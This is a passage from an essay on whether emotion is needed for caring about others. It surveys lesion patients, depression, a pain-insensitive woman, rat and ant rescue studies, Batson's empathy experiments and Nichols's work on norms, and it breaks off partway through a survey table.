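While the gambling task involves only the player's own money, Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) asked about harm to others. In their best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander on a footbridge can save them only by pushing a large man into its path. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* recounts that six patients with vmPFC damage endorsed harms of this kind more often than matched controls did. The patients answered much like everyone else when the dilemma didn't require them to hurt someone with their own hands. Like everyone else, they also rejected harms without this kind of justification, such as a teenage mother killing her unwanted newborn.

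Later studies linked these answers to arousal. In healthy people, a stronger skin response to a dilemma went with less willingness to endorse the harm, and patients with vmPFC damage showed no such response before endorsing it. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* also reports that these patients decide faster.

The patients' answers fit a loss of horror at pushing the man off the bridge just as well as they fit a loss of concern for him. Five other people were about to die, and someone who cared equally about all six might also push.

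The same patients can react strongly in other settings. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that patients with vmPFC damage reject unfair offers more often than comparison groups, apparently because they overreact to the unfairness. The paper questions whether a simple change in emotional responsiveness can explain both results. It also notes that the game's players won and lost real money, while the people who read the dilemmas only said what someone ought to do.

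Patients with vmPFC damage also judge actions mainly by outcome and tend to ignore intentions. They misjudge people who try to harm someone and fail, and people who do harm by accident. Someone who looks only at outcomes would push one person to their death to save five, whatever they felt. By contrast, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that people with damage to the hippocampus, a region known mainly for its role in memory, endorsed harm less often than controls and showed more arousal. This fits the idea that arousal holds people back from harming others. But because damage outside the vmPFC can also shift moral answers, a shift alone doesn't reveal its cause.

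An experiment by Patricia Lockwood and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing concern as defined earlier, because helping took effort. Participants chose between resting and squeezing a handle to earn rewards, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for another person. The 25 patients with vmPFC damage squeezed less hard for the other person than 15 patients with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people, and they were more easily put off by the effort. However, damage towards the side of the vmPFC made people more generous. This is decent evidence that the region supports helping when it takes effort. It doesn't settle whether the patients helped less because they felt less for the other person or because the other person's reward motivated them less for some other reason.

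### Damage in infancy

Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) examined two adults, aged 20 and 23, whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. One was injured when a vehicle ran over her, and the other had a tumour. Both had normal basic intelligence and had grown up in stable homes, but they lied, stole and neglected their own children, and neither showed much remorse. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes them as lacking empathy.

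Unlike Elliot, who still knew how people ought to behave, these two seemed never to have learned it. When they reasoned about dilemmas such as the stolen drug, they thought mostly about avoiding punishment, as young children do.

Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) made the comparison with larger, though still small, groups. They asked participants about simple situations in which a person could gain by breaking a rule or hurting someone. People whose vmPFC was damaged while they were growing up approved of the selfish act more often than comparison participants did. Those whose damage occurred in adulthood rejected selfish acts about as often as the comparison participants.

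The obvious explanation is that children need emotion to acquire concern, while adults can keep it with less. A toddler who snatches a toy sees another child cry, feels bad, and gradually learns to treat the other child's distress as a reason to stop. She couldn't learn this way if she never felt bad, but once she has learned the lesson, she may be able to apply it even when she feels little. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* similarly suggests that people injured later in life can compensate by drawing on experience they gained while their vmPFC was intact.

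However, that paper also gives a less interesting explanation, which is that distant brain areas may need input from the vmPFC to develop normally, in which case an early injury does more damage overall. The early patients also learn poorly from punishment in general, so they may miss moral lessons for the same reason they miss lessons about money. And doctors are unlikely to write up a child with a prefrontal injury who grows up kind. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* notes that the deficits may show only later in life, when social demands increase, which makes it hard to know how many injured children do grow up kind.

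The claim that adults keep their concern has a further problem. Taber-Thomas's adult-onset patients still judged selfish harm to be wrong, but concern also has to show in what people notice and do, and in adult patients this looks less well preserved. *The neurobiology of moral sense* describes patients with vmPFC damage as indifferent to violations of moral rules, with little empathy for the victims, and Lockwood's patients made less effort for others. So the contrast between early and late damage is strong for moral knowledge but much weaker for concern.

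If every human child needs emotion to learn to care about others, that would support the causal reading of the claim, though some other kind of agent might still learn to care in another way.

### Depression

Patients who lose feelings to brain damage don't always notice the loss. People with severe depression often notice it clearly, and say that the world has gone flat or distant and that nothing seems worth doing.

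The philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe, in *Experiences of Depression* (2015), bases his account on testimony of this kind, including answers to a questionnaire that he and his colleagues ran with the mental health charity SANE. He starts from the idea that people ordinarily experience things as offering possibilities. They see a guitar in the corner as something to play, and a friend's face at the window as a chance to talk. A disappointed person loses one possibility, such as a particular job. On Ratcliffe's account, a severely depressed person can lose a whole *kind* of possibility, so that she can't find anything enticing or imagine anything changing for the better. She still knows how to play the guitar, but she no longer feels drawn to play it. Other people can lose their significance in the same way, when she no longer experiences them as offering comfort or companionship.

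This seems like Kant's thought experiment, except that Kant removed displeasure as well as pleasure, and severe depression is often full of dread, guilt and despair. Some patients suffer intensely from the absence of feeling itself. The psychiatrist Karl Jaspers called this a feeling of having lost feeling. A mother may say that she feels nothing for her children, be tormented by it, and still get up at six to make their lunches. On Helm's theory she probably still cares about them, even without any joy or tenderness, because her torment is an emotion focused on them and fits her judgement that they matter.

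The testimony Ratcliffe collected therefore can't show what a person with no affect at all would be like. It also can't show that loss of feeling *causes* the loss of significance, because he treats them as a single change. On his view, bodily feeling is part of finding the world full of possibilities. Someone who thinks that fatigue or hopeless beliefs make things lose their significance, and that numbness follows, could accept most of what his respondents wrote.

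The term "depression" also covers two conditions that affect concern differently. *Anhedonia* is a loss of pleasure, or of interest in things that used to give pleasure. *Apathy* is a loss of motivation to start and continue activities. They often occur together, and in a 2018 review, Masud Husain and Jonathan Roiser argue that both may involve the same problem in weighing rewards against effort. Still, a man with anhedonia may visit his sick brother every Sunday and get no pleasure from it. A man with apathy may be delighted to see his brother if somebody drives him there, yet never think of going.

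The neurologist Dominique Laplane described extreme cases of this lack of initiative in people with damage deep in the brain. Left to themselves, they might sit for hours doing nothing without being bored. They could do even complicated tasks when someone asked them to.

The man with anhedonia seems to have concern without enjoyment, and few people would deny that his visits count. He may still feel worry or duty, so he isn't an example of concern without affect. The apathetic man is harder to describe because his delight suggests that his brother is important to him, but he lacks the readiness to act that Helm requires for caring. Someone who knows only that he never visits could easily think he is callous. Whether a person can like something without wanting it is a question for the later discussion of desire.

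### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron, a retired teacher from the Scottish Highlands, has lost much less feeling than these patients, and what she lacks is mostly unpleasant. Doctors discovered how unusual she was when, at 66, she needed almost no pain relief after hand surgery. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) describes her long history of painless cuts, burns and fractures. She often smelled her burning skin before she noticed the injury. She scored zero on standard anxiety and depression questionnaires, and told the researchers that she never panicked.

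They traced her condition to two genetic variants that reduce the activity of FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, one of the body's own cannabis-like chemicals. Her blood anandamide level was about 70 per cent higher than that of the controls. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) explains how one of the variants, a small deletion near the FAAH gene, makes that gene less active.

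Neither the case report nor the 2023 follow-up was designed to measure her concern for other people. The evidence comes from journalists and Cameron herself, and most of it suggests that she cares about others. According to the Taipei Times (2019), when a van driver ran her off the road and her car landed upside down in a ditch, she climbed out and went to comfort him because he was shaking, and noticed her own bruises later. Astral Codex Ten's *Profile* mentions her reputation for kindness and patience as a special education teacher. In a *New Yorker* profile by Ariel Levy, which patience_limited quotes in *A world without pain*, Cameron says she cries easily at sad stories and feels indignant about politicians, and then goes on a protest march.

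If these reports are accurate, a person can be kind and attentive to others with almost no fear, dread or lasting grief, which counts against the view that concern depends on being able to suffer a lot. But her case doesn't show that concern can exist without emotion, because she cries and gets indignant, and Habib and colleagues describe her as happy and optimistic. Cheerfulness and affection could motivate her concern the way worry does in other people.

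Her response to loss is less familiar. After her first husband killed himself, she went back to work the day after the funeral. She told Levy that she wasn't being cold, and that "when you can't help them anymore, then you have to help everyone else". Helm would expect prolonged grief from someone who had cared about her husband, so its absence would usually suggest that she hadn't. But she had tried to help him while he was alive, and afterwards she turned to people she could still help. Her pattern of responses may simply consist more of action than of emotion.

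It is uncertain how much of this comes from her genes. Astral Codex Ten reports that an amateur analysis of the UK Biobank, a large health database, found a few other people who have her combination of variants but no unusual resistance to pain. Matthew Hill, one of the scientists who studied her, has heard from half a dozen other people with pain insensitivity and told Levy that many of them "seemed nuts". *The Woman without Pain* (2020) reproduces a passage in which he warns that researchers based their whole picture of the condition on one person who happened to be pleasant.

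Cameron's daughter Amy has sometimes found her mother's calm maddening. In an excerpt from the profile posted in *A World Without Pain* (2020), Amy asks Cameron why she can't be a normal mother, and explains that normal mothers shout. Cameron can see why her calm is frustrating. People who are upset get angrier when she tells them everything is all right, and she thinks teenagers often don't want their problems solved.

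## How another's welfare comes to matter for its own sake

A female sea turtle digs a nest on a beach, lays about a hundred eggs, covers them with sand and swims away. She looks for food and avoids sharks, so her own welfare affects what she does, but nothing that happens to the hatchlings affects it. An animal could have all the hopes and fears that Helm describes and still be like the turtle, because they could all be focused on itself. We need something more to explain how another creature's welfare came to matter, and how it could matter for its own sake instead of as a means to the animal's own comfort.

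### Parental care

The best-known proposal is that mammals came to care about another's welfare for its own sake as parents. A newborn rat is blind and can't keep itself warm, so it dies if its mother is indifferent. *The Developmental Origins of the Social Brain* argues that parents who respond to signs of need raise more surviving young, and that the young in turn evolve distress signals that trigger care automatically.

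The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp proposed a brain mechanism for caring about another's welfare. According to Birch (2024), in *Emotionless Animals?*, he believed all mammals share seven basic emotions: SEEKING, FEAR, RAGE, CARE, LUST, PANIC and PLAY. The capitals mark these as ancient brain mechanisms that only roughly match the everyday words. He located them in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, and held that electrically stimulating each one produces a distinct kind of behaviour. CARE is the system behind a mother's nursing and tending of her young.

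The philosopher Patricia Churchland used similar findings in *Braintrust* (2011) to explain where morality comes from. She starts with self-care: any animal's brain has to keep the animal fed, warm and out of danger, and in vertebrates it does so partly through pain and fear. In mammals, she argues, evolution modified these circuits so that a mother responds to a threat to her pups much as she would to a threat to herself. Separation from them distresses her and reunion calms her, and the hormone oxytocin plays a large part in this. Further changes then extended these responses to mates, kin and companions.

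Her main example of this widening is the prairie vole, a small rodent that forms lasting pairs and whose males help raise the pups. Montane voles look much the same but don't pair up. The two species have different densities of receptors for oxytocin and a related hormone, vasopressin, in certain parts of the brain. This suggests that a modest change to old circuits could turn a mother's attachment to her pups into attachment to a partner. But the chemistry is more complicated. In 2023 Kristen Berendzen and colleagues bred prairie voles with no working oxytocin receptors, and the animals still formed pairs and raised young.

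Kauppinen argues that a mother's love isn't selfish just because it evolved by spreading her genes. People who think it is, he says, confuse the adaptive "purpose" of a trait with the purposes of the animal that has it. A mother rat knows nothing about genes. She also can't calculate what her pups will do for her later, so an emotion that moves her directly is a more reliable way of getting her to help them.

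Evolution could have led a mother to return a stray pup to the nest in two ways. It could have made the pup's cries unpleasant to her, so that she fetches the pup to stop the noise, or it could have made her want the pup to be safe. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argued in *Unto Others* (1998) that a mother who wanted only her own relief would be less reliable, since she could get it by moving out of earshot. This is a good reason to expect evolution to have produced some real concern for offspring. But a mother who also finds silence unpleasant, and can't easily leave her nest, might do nearly as well without that concern.

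### Doubts about animal emotions

Some scientists doubt that CARE is an emotion. Constructionists such as LeDoux and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett hold that the cortex must construct an emotion out of simpler signals. They accept that rats have circuits for maternal behaviour, but deny that activity in such a circuit is enough for a rat to feel anything in particular.

Birch illustrates Barrett's version of the theory with a person who sees a bear. Her heart races, but she feels fear only when her brain applies the concept of fear to the sight and the racing heart. This concept is abstract. It covers running from a bear, hesitating before going on stage to tell jokes, and freezing at an email about a job application, though what the person sees and does in each case has little in common with the others. People group these cases together partly because they share expectations about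 how someone should respond to a threat. If rats can't learn a concept like this, they don't feel fear, and presumably they don't feel compassion either.

Barrett tries to soften this conclusion by saying that a mouse's fear is real for the humans who observe it. Birch replies with a story about a mouse that startles in front of a video camera. A scientist watches the recording years later and decides that the mouse was afraid. On Barrett's view, the mouse was afraid from the scientist's perspective, but wouldn't have been if nobody had watched the recording. Since watching it makes no difference to the mouse, Birch thinks it is simpler to ask what the mouse felt.

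He prefers to compare emotions to smells. A perfumer's concepts change what she smells, but "citrus" still picks out a real similarity among certain smells. Emotion concepts may likewise pick out real patterns in an animal's own brain and body, and a rat might learn to recognise such patterns without language or social norms. But it may not group them as people do. A dog has no obvious use for the category "lavender", and a mother rat may have feelings about her pups that no English word fits.

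Birch thinks the current evidence can't decide between these theories. Even if Barrett is right, he adds, animals could still have experiences that feel good or bad. Such feelings would be enough to keep a mother rat returning to her pups, so the parental-care account could still explain affect. But it wouldn't by itself explain empathic concern, which is directed at another's welfare, because an uninterpreted bad feeling isn't directed at anything. On Barrett's theory, parents may have tended their young for millions of years before any animal felt concern for its young.

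### Rats and a locked tube

Experiments on helping can narrow down what an animal is trying to achieve, though they can't directly show what it feels. *The Developmental Origins of the Social Brain* describes one in which rats had learned to press a lever for food. When pressing it also gave an electric shock to a rat beside them, they held back. The paper infers that rats find another rat's pain unpleasant. That is reasonable, but the rats may only have wanted the commotion to stop.

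Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Helping a cagemate in need*, shut one rat in a plastic tube and let its cagemate loose in the arena around it. Only the free rat could open the tube, by tipping the door over, and nobody trained it to do so. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 free rats became regular openers, compared with 5 of 40 in the control groups, where the tube was empty or contained a toy rat. The falling door startled the rats at first, but later they opened it quickly, in the same way each time, and didn't freeze when it fell, which suggests they were opening it on purpose.

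To test whether the free rats just wanted company, the researchers also changed the set-up so that the trapped rat could leave the tube only into a separate arena. Nine rats from the original experiment kept opening the door for a cagemate but stopped opening it when the tube was empty. Other rats could open two tubes, one holding a cagemate and the other five chocolate chips. They opened both equally quickly and left an average of one or two chips for the cagemate, while rats tested without a trapped cagemate ate nearly all five.

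To find out whether emotion drove the helping, Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016), in *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, injected free rats with midazolam, a drug that doctors use against anxiety. Over 12 days, the average number of openings was:

| Injection | Trapped cagemate | Chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Saline (no drug) | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Low dose of midazolam | 3.9 | 7.0 |
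| High dose of midazolam | 1.0 | 5.0 |

The high dose nearly abolished helping, yet rats on the same dose could still open a door to reach chocolate. The researchers conclude that the drug blocked an emotional response that helping requires. But the chocolate test is a weaker control than it looks, because the drugged rats opened that door more often than the undrugged ones. Drugs of this type make rats hungrier, and hunger could have made up for some sluggishness. Each chocolate group also had only eight rats, and the low dose hardly changed how often rats freed a cagemate.

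Another group of rats received nadolol, which blocks some of the body's arousal but doesn't enter the brain. They helped about as often as rats given saline. Similarly, people with autonomic failure played the gambling task well without the usual bodily signals.

If the high dose did work by reducing anxiety, that would show that an unpleasant feeling moves rats to help, but not that they help for the cagemate's sake. A rat that opened the door only to relieve its own anxiety would also stop once a drug had relieved it. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that the rats might be acting to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat." Another result from 2016 suggests that distress can also hinder helping. Before the helping sessions, the researchers measured how much of the stress hormone corticosterone each free rat released when it saw its cagemate trapped.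 The rats with the strongest response later helped least.

### The case for company

Silberberg, Allouch and Sandfort (2014) argue in *Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain “rescue” behavior in rats* that the free rats wanted company. When opening the door released the trapped rat into a distant compartment from the first session, free rats didn't learn to open it. The nine rats in the 2011 experiment had learned the task when it still brought them company, and may have continued from habit. Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues report that rats also released others from a pool of water to dry ground, but did so for company and because they liked being near the pool.

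Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, question whether the trapped rats were in distress. Rats burrow, and a tube resembles a burrow. In an earlier experiment by Hachiga and colleagues, rats that had spent ten minutes locked in a tube learned to press a lever to get back in. Nugroho and colleagues locked rats in a tube for most of four sessions and then left it open. In the fifth session, the rats spent more time in and near it than chance would predict. This is weaker evidence than the lever result, because rats could like an open tube and still dislike a locked one. But if the trapped rats were comfortable, there was no distress for the free rats to relieve. Nugroho and colleagues also cite an experiment in which free rats kept away from a cylinder so small that the rat inside couldn't turn round and clearly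 struggled.

However, *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, a review, reports that rats free partners even when they can't make contact with them afterwards, but only if the partner is stressed. The review concludes that their help might be based on empathic concern. In *Animal empathy reconsidered*, Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026) judge that rats have some variant of empathy but not the full human kind, and doubt that more rat experiments will settle the matter.

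Free rats probably help trapped cagemates partly to have company, and some of the remaining help may well be a response to the trapped rat's condition. Even then, the free rat could be trying to make itself feel better.

### Ants that dig out their nestmates

In *Ants, Cataglyphis cursor, Use Precisely Directed Rescue Behavior to Free Entrapped Relatives* (2009), Nowbahari, Scohier and colleagues tied ants down with nylon thread, partly buried them in sand, and put each one near a group of five others. The ants ignored outsiders but helped victims from their own nest, and their efforts were surprisingly well aimed. *Do They Know What They Are Doing?* reviews the evidence for this precision and concludes that ant rescuers can identify exactly what is holding a victim and direct their efforts at it.

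*Transcriptional predictors of rescue behaviour in ants* lists four conditions for rescue, none of which concerns what the rescuer wants. The victim must be in immediate danger, and the rescuer's response must suit the situation, involve some sacrifice or risk, and bring the rescuer no direct benefit. The paper reports that 25 ant species have met these conditions, and explains their behaviour by kin selection, since ants usually rescue close relatives.

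Ants may rescue their nestmates without wanting anything for them. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?* describes how buried leaf-cutting ants make a rasping noise that brings their nestmates to dig. In another species, the main trigger for digging is carbon dioxide from the victim's body. An ant that digs wherever it detects carbon dioxide can rescue a nestmate without registering that it is in trouble. Nobody has shown that ants feel nothing, and they would have emotions under Damasio's broad definition. But if rescue alone were proof of concern, it would prove concern in ants as well as in rats.

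One point in favour of empathy in rats is that their helping wasn't an inherited routine. Their ancestors never encountered plastic doors, and the rats took about a week to work out how to open one. Newen and colleagues include flexibility in their account of empathy partly to rule out hard-wired helping. But flexible behaviour shows only that an animal has a goal, and that goal could be company or its own relief.

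### Batson's escape experiments

In the 1970s and 1980s the psychologist Daniel Batson worked out how to tell concern for another person from a wish for relief. Someone who sees another person suffering may feel personal distress and want her own distress to stop, which she can achieve by either helping or leaving. If she feels empathic concern, she wants the other person to be better off, and leaving won't achieve that. So when leaving is easy, we would expect distressed people to leave and concerned people to help anyway.

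In 1981 Batson and colleagues tested this on 44 female students. Each watched a video of an actress, Elaine, believing that she was seeing another student receive electric shocks live and react badly to them. After two of ten rounds, the experimenter offered the student a chance to take Elaine's place. In the easy-escape condition, a student who declined could leave, because she had agreed to watch only the first two rounds. In the hard-escape condition, a student who declined would have to watch all ten. To raise or lower empathy, the experimenters led each student to believe that Elaine's interests and values were either similar to hers or very different.

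If empathy only made the students more upset, easy escape should have reduced helping in both groups. If it made them concerned for Elaine, escape should have mattered only to the students with low empathy. These are the proportions who offered to take the shocks:

| | Easy escape | Hard escape |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

Most low-empathy students left when they could, but very few high-empathy students did. With only 11 students in each condition, the exact percentages are unreliable, but Batson's group found the same general pattern in later experiments that raised empathy by other means.

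The results count against the simplest selfish explanation, that people help in order to stop watching, but they don't rule out subtler ones. A student who leaves the laboratory will still remember Elaine, so she might help to avoid feeling guilty later. Robert Cialdini suggested that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. Batson and others spent years testing such explanations one at a time. In one study, people with high empathy still helped when they expected something else to improve their mood. Kauppinen regards this work as evidence that people can want another's good for its own sake, but notes that the debate continues.

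Carvalheiro and colleagues (2019) ran a version of the escape test on rats by adding a dark compartment, which rats prefer to a bright arena. All but one of the rats that could retreat there still learned to free their trapped cagemate, though they took longer than rats that could not retreat. This is some evidence that the rats were not helping only to relieve their own distress, but freeing the cagemate also gave them a companion, which may have motivated them.

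### Oneness

Cialdini and colleagues raised a different objection in 1997. They argued that we help people we feel close to because we see part of ourselves in them, so the help isn't really selfless. They asked students to imagine that a near-stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative was in trouble, such as being evicted, and to say how much they would help. The students also rated their "oneness" with the person, partly by choosing among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. Empathic concern and willingness to help both rose with closeness. But once the researchers took oneness into account, concern predicted little of the students' willingness to help.

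Batson and colleagues replied the same year with experiments about a student called Katie Banks, who was struggling to look after her younger brother and sister after their parents died. They asked some participants to imagine how Katie felt and others to stay objective, and told them that she attended either their own university or a rival one. Participants who imagined her feelings offered more help in both cases, and measures of merging between self and other didn't explain the increase. Batson also objected that Cialdini's students had only predicted what they would do for someone in an imaginary situation.

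The meaning of "oneness" is also a problem, because someone can feel at one with another person and still know that they are separate. A father may say that his daughter is part of him, but when she breaks her arm, he gets treatment for her, not himself. His closeness to her may explain why he cares, but she is still the person he cares about. The same distinction applies to Churchland's idea that mammals extended self-care to their young. If the mother's alarm is focused on the pup, it is alarm for the pup, even if it runs on circuits that once protected only her.

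### Favouring one child

Concern for one person can be bad for others. In a 1995 study, Batson and colleagues played participants an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness. She was on a waiting list for a charity that could make her remaining time more comfortable. The participants could move her up the list, but they knew this would delay help for children who were in greater need or had waited longer. Of those who had tried to imagine how she felt during the interview, 73 per cent moved her up, compared with 33 per cent of those who had tried to stay objective.

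The effect doesn't seem to depend on people thinking favouritism is fair. In a companion experiment about assigning tasks, people who played favourites out of empathy agreed with everyone else that doing so was less fair and less moral.

The psychologist Paul Bloom built his case in *Against Empathy* (2016) on results like these. *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy* (Persson and Savulescu, 2017) quotes his charges at length. He compares empathy to a spotlight that picks out a few people here and now and leaves everyone else in the dark. He argues that it is biased towards people who are near, familiar and attractive, and that it is "innumerate", since nobody can feel the pain of a thousand people a thousand times as strongly as the pain of one. He also argues that it can fuel violence, because people who feel a victim's suffering may want to hurt whoever caused it.

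The philosopher Jesse Prinz makes similar charges and cites the waiting-list experiment as an example of preferential treatment. He also claims that empathy isn't very motivating. Persson and Savulescu point out that this fits badly with his other complaints, since empathy could hardly lead people to favour Sheri if it didn't move them.

Bloom uses "empathy" to mean affective empathy, feeling what you think someone else feels. He treats cognitive empathy as morally neutral, since torturers and con men also need to know what their victims feel. He supports compassion, as his subtitle, *The Case for Rational Compassion*, indicates. A doctor with a terrified patient doesn't have to be terrified too, and will probably do a better job if she is calm and kind. Bloom adds that it is odd to talk of empathy for the millions of people who have malaria, but normal to feel compassion for them.

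So Bloom isn't arguing that people should do without emotion. Compassion is ordinarily understood as an emotion, and Batson's empathic concern is very close to it. Prinz doesn't reject emotion either, since he would have people rely on anger and guilt.

Persson and Savulescu doubt that compassion is any fairer than empathy. People feel more of it for someone nearby whom they know, and more for one identifiable person than for a crowd. The study of Sheri supports them more strongly than they say. Batson measured empathy by asking people how compassionate, tender and moved they felt, so the feeling that led his participants to move her up the list was probably the one Bloom wants to keep. Bloom would have to reply that the compassion he defends is "rational", meaning that people use reasoning to decide where to direct it.

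That is close to Persson and Savulescu's own proposal, except that they want reason to direct empathy too. They define empathy as vividly imagining what another person feels, without necessarily feeling it, and point out that we can do this at will. Someone who notices that she has ignored a man's suffering because he is dirty can ask whether dirt makes suffering matter less, and then try to imagine what he is going through. She can take in a disaster by imagining one victim's suffering and reminding herself that every other victim's is just as real. They admit that this will correct the bias only partly.

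They also argue that without empathy we might not care about anyone. A man who grabs a pedestrian before she steps in front of a bus has no time to imagine her feelings, but they suggest he acts from a habit that past empathy built up. This may be true of most people. However, they also say that people who have never felt pain can't properly empathise with those in pain, and Jo Cameron, who has felt very little, reportedly comforted the driver who had run her off the road. She may have been drawing on other feelings she shares with people, such as sadness. But if the reports are right, she didn't need much experience of pain to be kind to people who were hurt or frightened.

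### In what sense emotion was an achievement

Emotion gave mammals a way to look after their young that is more flexible than an ant's response to a rasping noise. Similar feelings can also support cooperation without the animals keeping track of favors. Kauppinen describes capuchin monkeys that let others take some of their food, apparently because a friendly attitude in one monkey encourages the same attitude in the other.

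These feelings don't extend to everyone. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, 33 of 47 rats became openers when the trapped rat belonged to a familiar strain, but only 5 of 24 did when the strain was unfamiliar. This difference didn't depend on relatedness, since rats fostered from birth with another strain later helped strangers of that strain but not of their own. The result supports Churchland's idea that attachment can spread beyond kin. It also shows how limited that spread can be, because the rats helped another strain only after being raised with it.

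So emotion led animals to look after the few others whose survival or cooperation helped spread their own genes. Parents have to favour their own young, so the partiality that Bloom complains about was part of how this worked. There is no obvious reason why natural selection would have produced concern for strangers on a waiting list in proportion to their need, and people who want to have that concern must develop it partly by other means.

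For mammals, then, the causal reading of the claim that emotion makes others matter is plausible, if "emotion" can include simpler kinds of affect. It doesn't follow that only emotion could have produced concern. Natural selection acted on animals already motivated by pain, fear and pleasure, and redirecting these was easier than developing a new source of motivation. An engineer who makes one artificial agent's needs depend on another's doesn't have to start with these feelings.

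## How guilt, anger and sympathy give norms their hold

Sympathy reaches relatives, friends and the occasional stranger we happen to see. Yet people also pay taxes that help others they would dislike, and feed travellers they will never meet again. Kauppinen reports wide agreement that humans manage this through social norms, shared standards that a group enforces with anything from a frown to exile. A host who feels nothing for a hungry traveller may still feed him because she knows her neighbours would think badly of her if she didn't.

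That isn't yet concern for him. If it were, she would think it wrong to turn him away even in a village where nobody minded.

### Pushing someone off a swing

In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed a test, the moral/conventional task, for whether people think of a wrong in this way. His teacher Lawrence Kohlberg believed that for children under about six, "wrong" means little more than "likely to be punished". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Turiel doubted this. He and colleagues such as Judith Smetana described familiar misbehaviour to children, such as pushing someone off a swing or wearing pyjamas to school, and asked questions like these:

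- Is it wrong, and how bad is it?
- Would it be all right if the teacher said there was no rule against it?
- Would it be all right at another school, or in another country?
- Why is it wrong?

If a child says that pushing is wrong, and would still be wrong both with the teacher's permission and in other places, the researchers score her as treating it as a moral wrong. If she says that permission or a change of school would make it all right, they score her as treating it as a conventional one. They also sort her reasons. Children usually explain moral wrongs by harm, unfairness or someone's rights, and conventional ones by custom, the teacher's orders or the risk of punishment.

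By their fourth birthday, most children respond differently to moral violations, such as pushing, than to breaches of convention. This is strong evidence against Kohlberg's view that young children judge acts by whether they are punished. A four-year-old who says that pushing is still wrong when the teacher allows it can't simply be reporting what the teacher punishes.

It is less clear that the test picks out *moral* judgements. Turiel took his criteria from philosophers who were trying to define morality but never agreed on a definition. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, doubts that moral judgement is a distinctive kind of judgement at all. Even if he is right, people treat some norms as binding without anyone's say-so, and we can still ask why.

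### Spitting at the dinner table

Turiel thought that a child sees the boy crying under the swing and works out that pushing him was wrong. The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks the child also needs to be upset. In *Norms with feeling*, Nichols (2002) argues that the special standing of some norms depends on both a "normative theory", meaning information about which acts are forbidden, and an affective mechanism that makes some of those acts distressing. Neither is enough alone. The suffering of earthquake victims upsets us even though nobody has broken a rule, and wearing pyjamas to school breaks a rule without upsetting anyone much.

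This predicts that a norm against something upsetting should have the same standing even if the act does no obvious harm. Nichols tested it with disgust. In one story, a dinner guest snorts and spits into his water before drinking it. In another, a guest breaks a rule of etiquette by drinking his soup straight from the bowl. When participants heard that the hosts had given permission beforehand, they tended to excuse drinking the soup but not the spitting. As *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) summarises the results, American children judged disgusting breaches to be serious, independent of authority and wrong everywhere. College students also judged them serious and independent of authority, but not wrong everywhere. In a further experiment, Nichols found that students who were less easily disgusted were more willing to let the hosts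 decide what was acceptable.

Many of the rules in Erasmus's 1530 manual of manners for boys have since disappeared, such as the one about which shoulder to hang a napkin over. In *On the genealogy of norms*, Nichols (2002) found that sixteenth-century rules against disgusting acts were much more likely to survive than other rules of etiquette. Emotion may therefore affect which norms a society keeps, as well as how strongly people hold them.

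Sympathy with the victim may not be the only source of the distress we feel at a harmful act. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) propose that we often judge an act by imagining what it would feel like to *do* it. In one experiment, they varied how unpleasant an act would be to perform and how much suffering people expected it to cause. Each had a large, separate effect on how harshly people judged the act. Someone who shudders at the thought of pushing the large man off the footbridge may be recoiling from the push rather than feeling for the man. This fits Nichols's theory, but it means that a norm against harm can get some of its hold from squeamishness rather than concern.

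### Two challenges

Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron argued in *Unsentimental Ethics* (2009) that the content of a transgression matters more than the feelings it arouses. In Nichols's study, the hosts' permission to spit doesn't stop the other guests from being revolted. If participants had those guests in mind, they were condemning an ordinary case of treating people badly, and Nichols hadn't separated disgust from harm. His result with less squeamish students doesn't rule this out, since they may expect others at the table to mind less.

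Acts that nobody else sees make a better test. Kelly and colleagues describe a 1993 study in which Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked people in Brazil and the United States about such acts, including privately cleaning a toilet bowl with the national flag. Participants of low socioeconomic status judged them serious moral wrongs, even though nobody was there to be offended. This supports Nichols, but better-off participants were more permissive, which also shows how much these judgments depend on upbringing.

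Kelly and colleagues made the opposite challenge. If Turiel or Nichols is right, people should think harmful acts are wrong whatever an authority says. But researchers had almost always asked about the sort of harm that happens in a playground. In an online survey of 1,635 adults, Kelly and colleagues asked about a wider range of acts, each in a version where an authority prohibited it and a version where none did. These are the percentages who said the act was OK:

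| Act | Not prohibited | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physical abuse in commando training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive child | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping a drunken sailor | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

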